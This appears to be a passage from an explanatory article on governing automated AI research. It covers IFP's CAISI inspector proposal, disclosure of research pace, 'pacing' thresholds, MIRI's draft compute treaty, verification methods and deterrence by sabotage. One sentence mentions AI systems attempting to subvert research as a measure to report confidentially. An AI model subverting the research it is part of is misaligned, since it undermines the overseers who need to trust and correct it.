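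All of this still relies on companies to measure themselves honestly. IFP wants the US government to build up its own expertise at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside AI companies. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power plants, with real-time access to monitoring data.

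Companies can reasonably object that each additional person with access could leak their secrets. A government could also misuse what its inspectors learn, for example to favour one company over another. Banks and drug companies already give regulators confidential information, so these problems aren't new, but AI research secrets would attract unusually capable spies. An outside evaluator such as METR is less exposed to political pressure, but a company can refuse to invite it back unless it has a legal right of access.

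### Publishing evidence without helping others go faster

Evidence that would help the public judge the danger of automated AI research could also help a rival speed up its own research. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its redactions from METR's report, and two proposals handle the problem differently.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider staff surveys fairly harmless to share. For more sensitive measures, including compute use and attempts by AI systems to subvert research, they suggest confidential reports to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

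IFP prefers public disclosure in most cases. It argues that leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general science, so publishing it would hardly change who is ahead. It would make exceptions for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. It opposes a legal duty to publish technical data and would limit disclosure duties to risk management.

Industry totals protect secrets, but they can hide a large speedup at one company. If two of three leading companies progress at their old pace while the third goes three times as fast, the average is about 1.7 times the old pace, which would look like a moderate speedup everywhere. With so few companies, each could also subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

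Reporting the pace of research separately from the methods behind it would help. If a company says that AI now does a quarter of its research from start to finish, a rival learns that this is possible but not how to do it. IFP also wants companies to break down their progress by source, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and better data. A rival could use that to decide where to spend its money, so the breakdown is better suited to a confidential report. Companies could publish their overall pace, the share of work AI does alone and serious incidents at much less risk.

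### What "pacing" would mean

Better information alone doesn't slow AI development. In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to pause it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for a slowdown.

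IFP reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have also publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace. This broad support commits nobody to much, because "pacing" can mean anything from slightly slower training to a complete halt. IFP found that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims. IFP sees real evidence that companies are moving quickly towards automated research, but thinks the case for the dangers, and for pacing as the remedy, depends more on argument.

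IFP proposes a narrower version:

1. Experts decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each.
2. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move staff and compute out of that research.
3. The company uses them to serve customers and build new applications, or for work on safety and on society's defences.

The effect on speed could be fairly modest. Under Cotra's formula, a company that moved half of its research labour and experiment compute elsewhere would improve its software half as fast. If its software had been improving at three times the old pace, it would still improve at 1.5 times the old pace.

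Slowing AI progress could delay benefits such as new medicines, but a temporary slowdown would delay them less than it might seem. Suppose AI would otherwise progress at three times the old pace, and pacing holds it to 1.5 times for a year. At the end of the year, AI is behind by 18 months of old-pace progress. Once the limit ends and progress returns to three times the old pace, the industry covers that ground in six months, so whatever depends on the most advanced models arrives about six months late. Many benefits of existing models might arrive sooner, because more staff and chips would be working on them. The loss would be much greater if a temporary limit became permanent.

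A body that can redirect the most valuable computers in the country will have reasons to keep its power, and large companies might shape the thresholds to shut out smaller ones. IFP acknowledges this danger and says that any measure should avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. Narrow thresholds that experts publish in advance would help, but officials would still need some discretion because nobody can list every dangerous kind of research beforehand.

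Using compute to serve customers or do safety research can also speed up later AI research, because serving customers brings in money for more chips and safety research can improve models' general abilities. Pacing of this kind could therefore delay the next acceleration without making it smaller.

The hardest objection to a pause is that rivals might not stop. Part of IFP's answer is to keep the United States ahead, through tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights, so that it can slow down without falling behind. But China has little reason to join an agreement that keeps it in second place, so these measures may make a joint pause harder to negotiate even as they make a one-sided pause safer.

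So far, these appeals have mostly led to preparation. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, and IFP wants them to use it to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to check compliance. Anthropic has since said that its own threshold has been met, but this doesn't require it to stop.

### A treaty that limits training and research

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the threshold at which the American state laws start to apply.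 People could keep using existing AI models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors can monitor it. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned amount of training, so a small hidden cluster wouldn't be much use for banned training.

A limit on compute gets weaker as software improves. If training efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^24 calculations will achieve in a little over four years what now takes 10^26. If AI doubled the rate of software progress, this would take about two years. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

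The ban on research into better training methods is the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can work out a better method on paper. Supporters can reply that most ideas are worth little until tested, and that large tests need chips the inspectors are watching. This is a fairly good reply if useful experiments have to be large. If small ones are enough, the ban would be much easier to evade, and a software-driven intelligence explosion is also most likely in that case.

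Inspectors would also have to find out what the permitted chips are doing. IFP describes four methods that engineers are developing:

- meters that infer the type of work from a data centre's power use
- secure features in the chips that can confirm how their owner uses them
- spot checks that run a small sample of the work again to see whether it matches what the owner declared
- a trusted AI inspector that examines secret data, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped

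Spot checks can be effective even when they cover few jobs. If a company hides 300 forbidden jobs among its others and inspectors repeat a random 1% of the total, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. A power meter would be much less useful for detecting automated research, because agents that design experiments and agents that answer customers both run on inference compute and may draw power in the same way. None of these methods can find undeclared data centres, so IFP expects intelligence agencies to search for them.

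IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on these methods, even by a generous count. Without them, it warns, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. MIRI's team thinks its treaty would work with current technology but acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### Deterrence by sabotage

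States might also restrain each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government afraid of a rival's bid for AI dominance could spy on the project, hack it and, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. If every government expected this response, none would gain by racing ahead. The paper models the idea on nuclear deterrence.

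The threat works only if rivals can see the danger in time. Satellites can show them a new data centre being built, but a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen on chips that are already running. Even the company developing the AI might need nine months to be sure that its progress had doubled. A foreign government would have to rely on spies, and could easily act too late or attack over a false alarm.

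A partial attack might also achieve little. If a developer could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers and lost 90% of its chips, it could still run two million. It would have far fewer chips for experiments and training, which would probably slow its research more than losing AI workers would. But if the weights had already leaked, the attack wouldn't affect copies elsewhere.

Defenders of deterrence can answer that fear of an attack may be enough to make governments cautious, even if nobody knows exactly what would provoke one. That uncertainty could restrain a government considering racing, but it could also lead a frightened one to attack ordinary commercial data centres. Tools for verifying compliance with a treaty would reduce this danger even without a treaty, because a country that could prove what its data centres were doing would give its rivals less reason to attack them.
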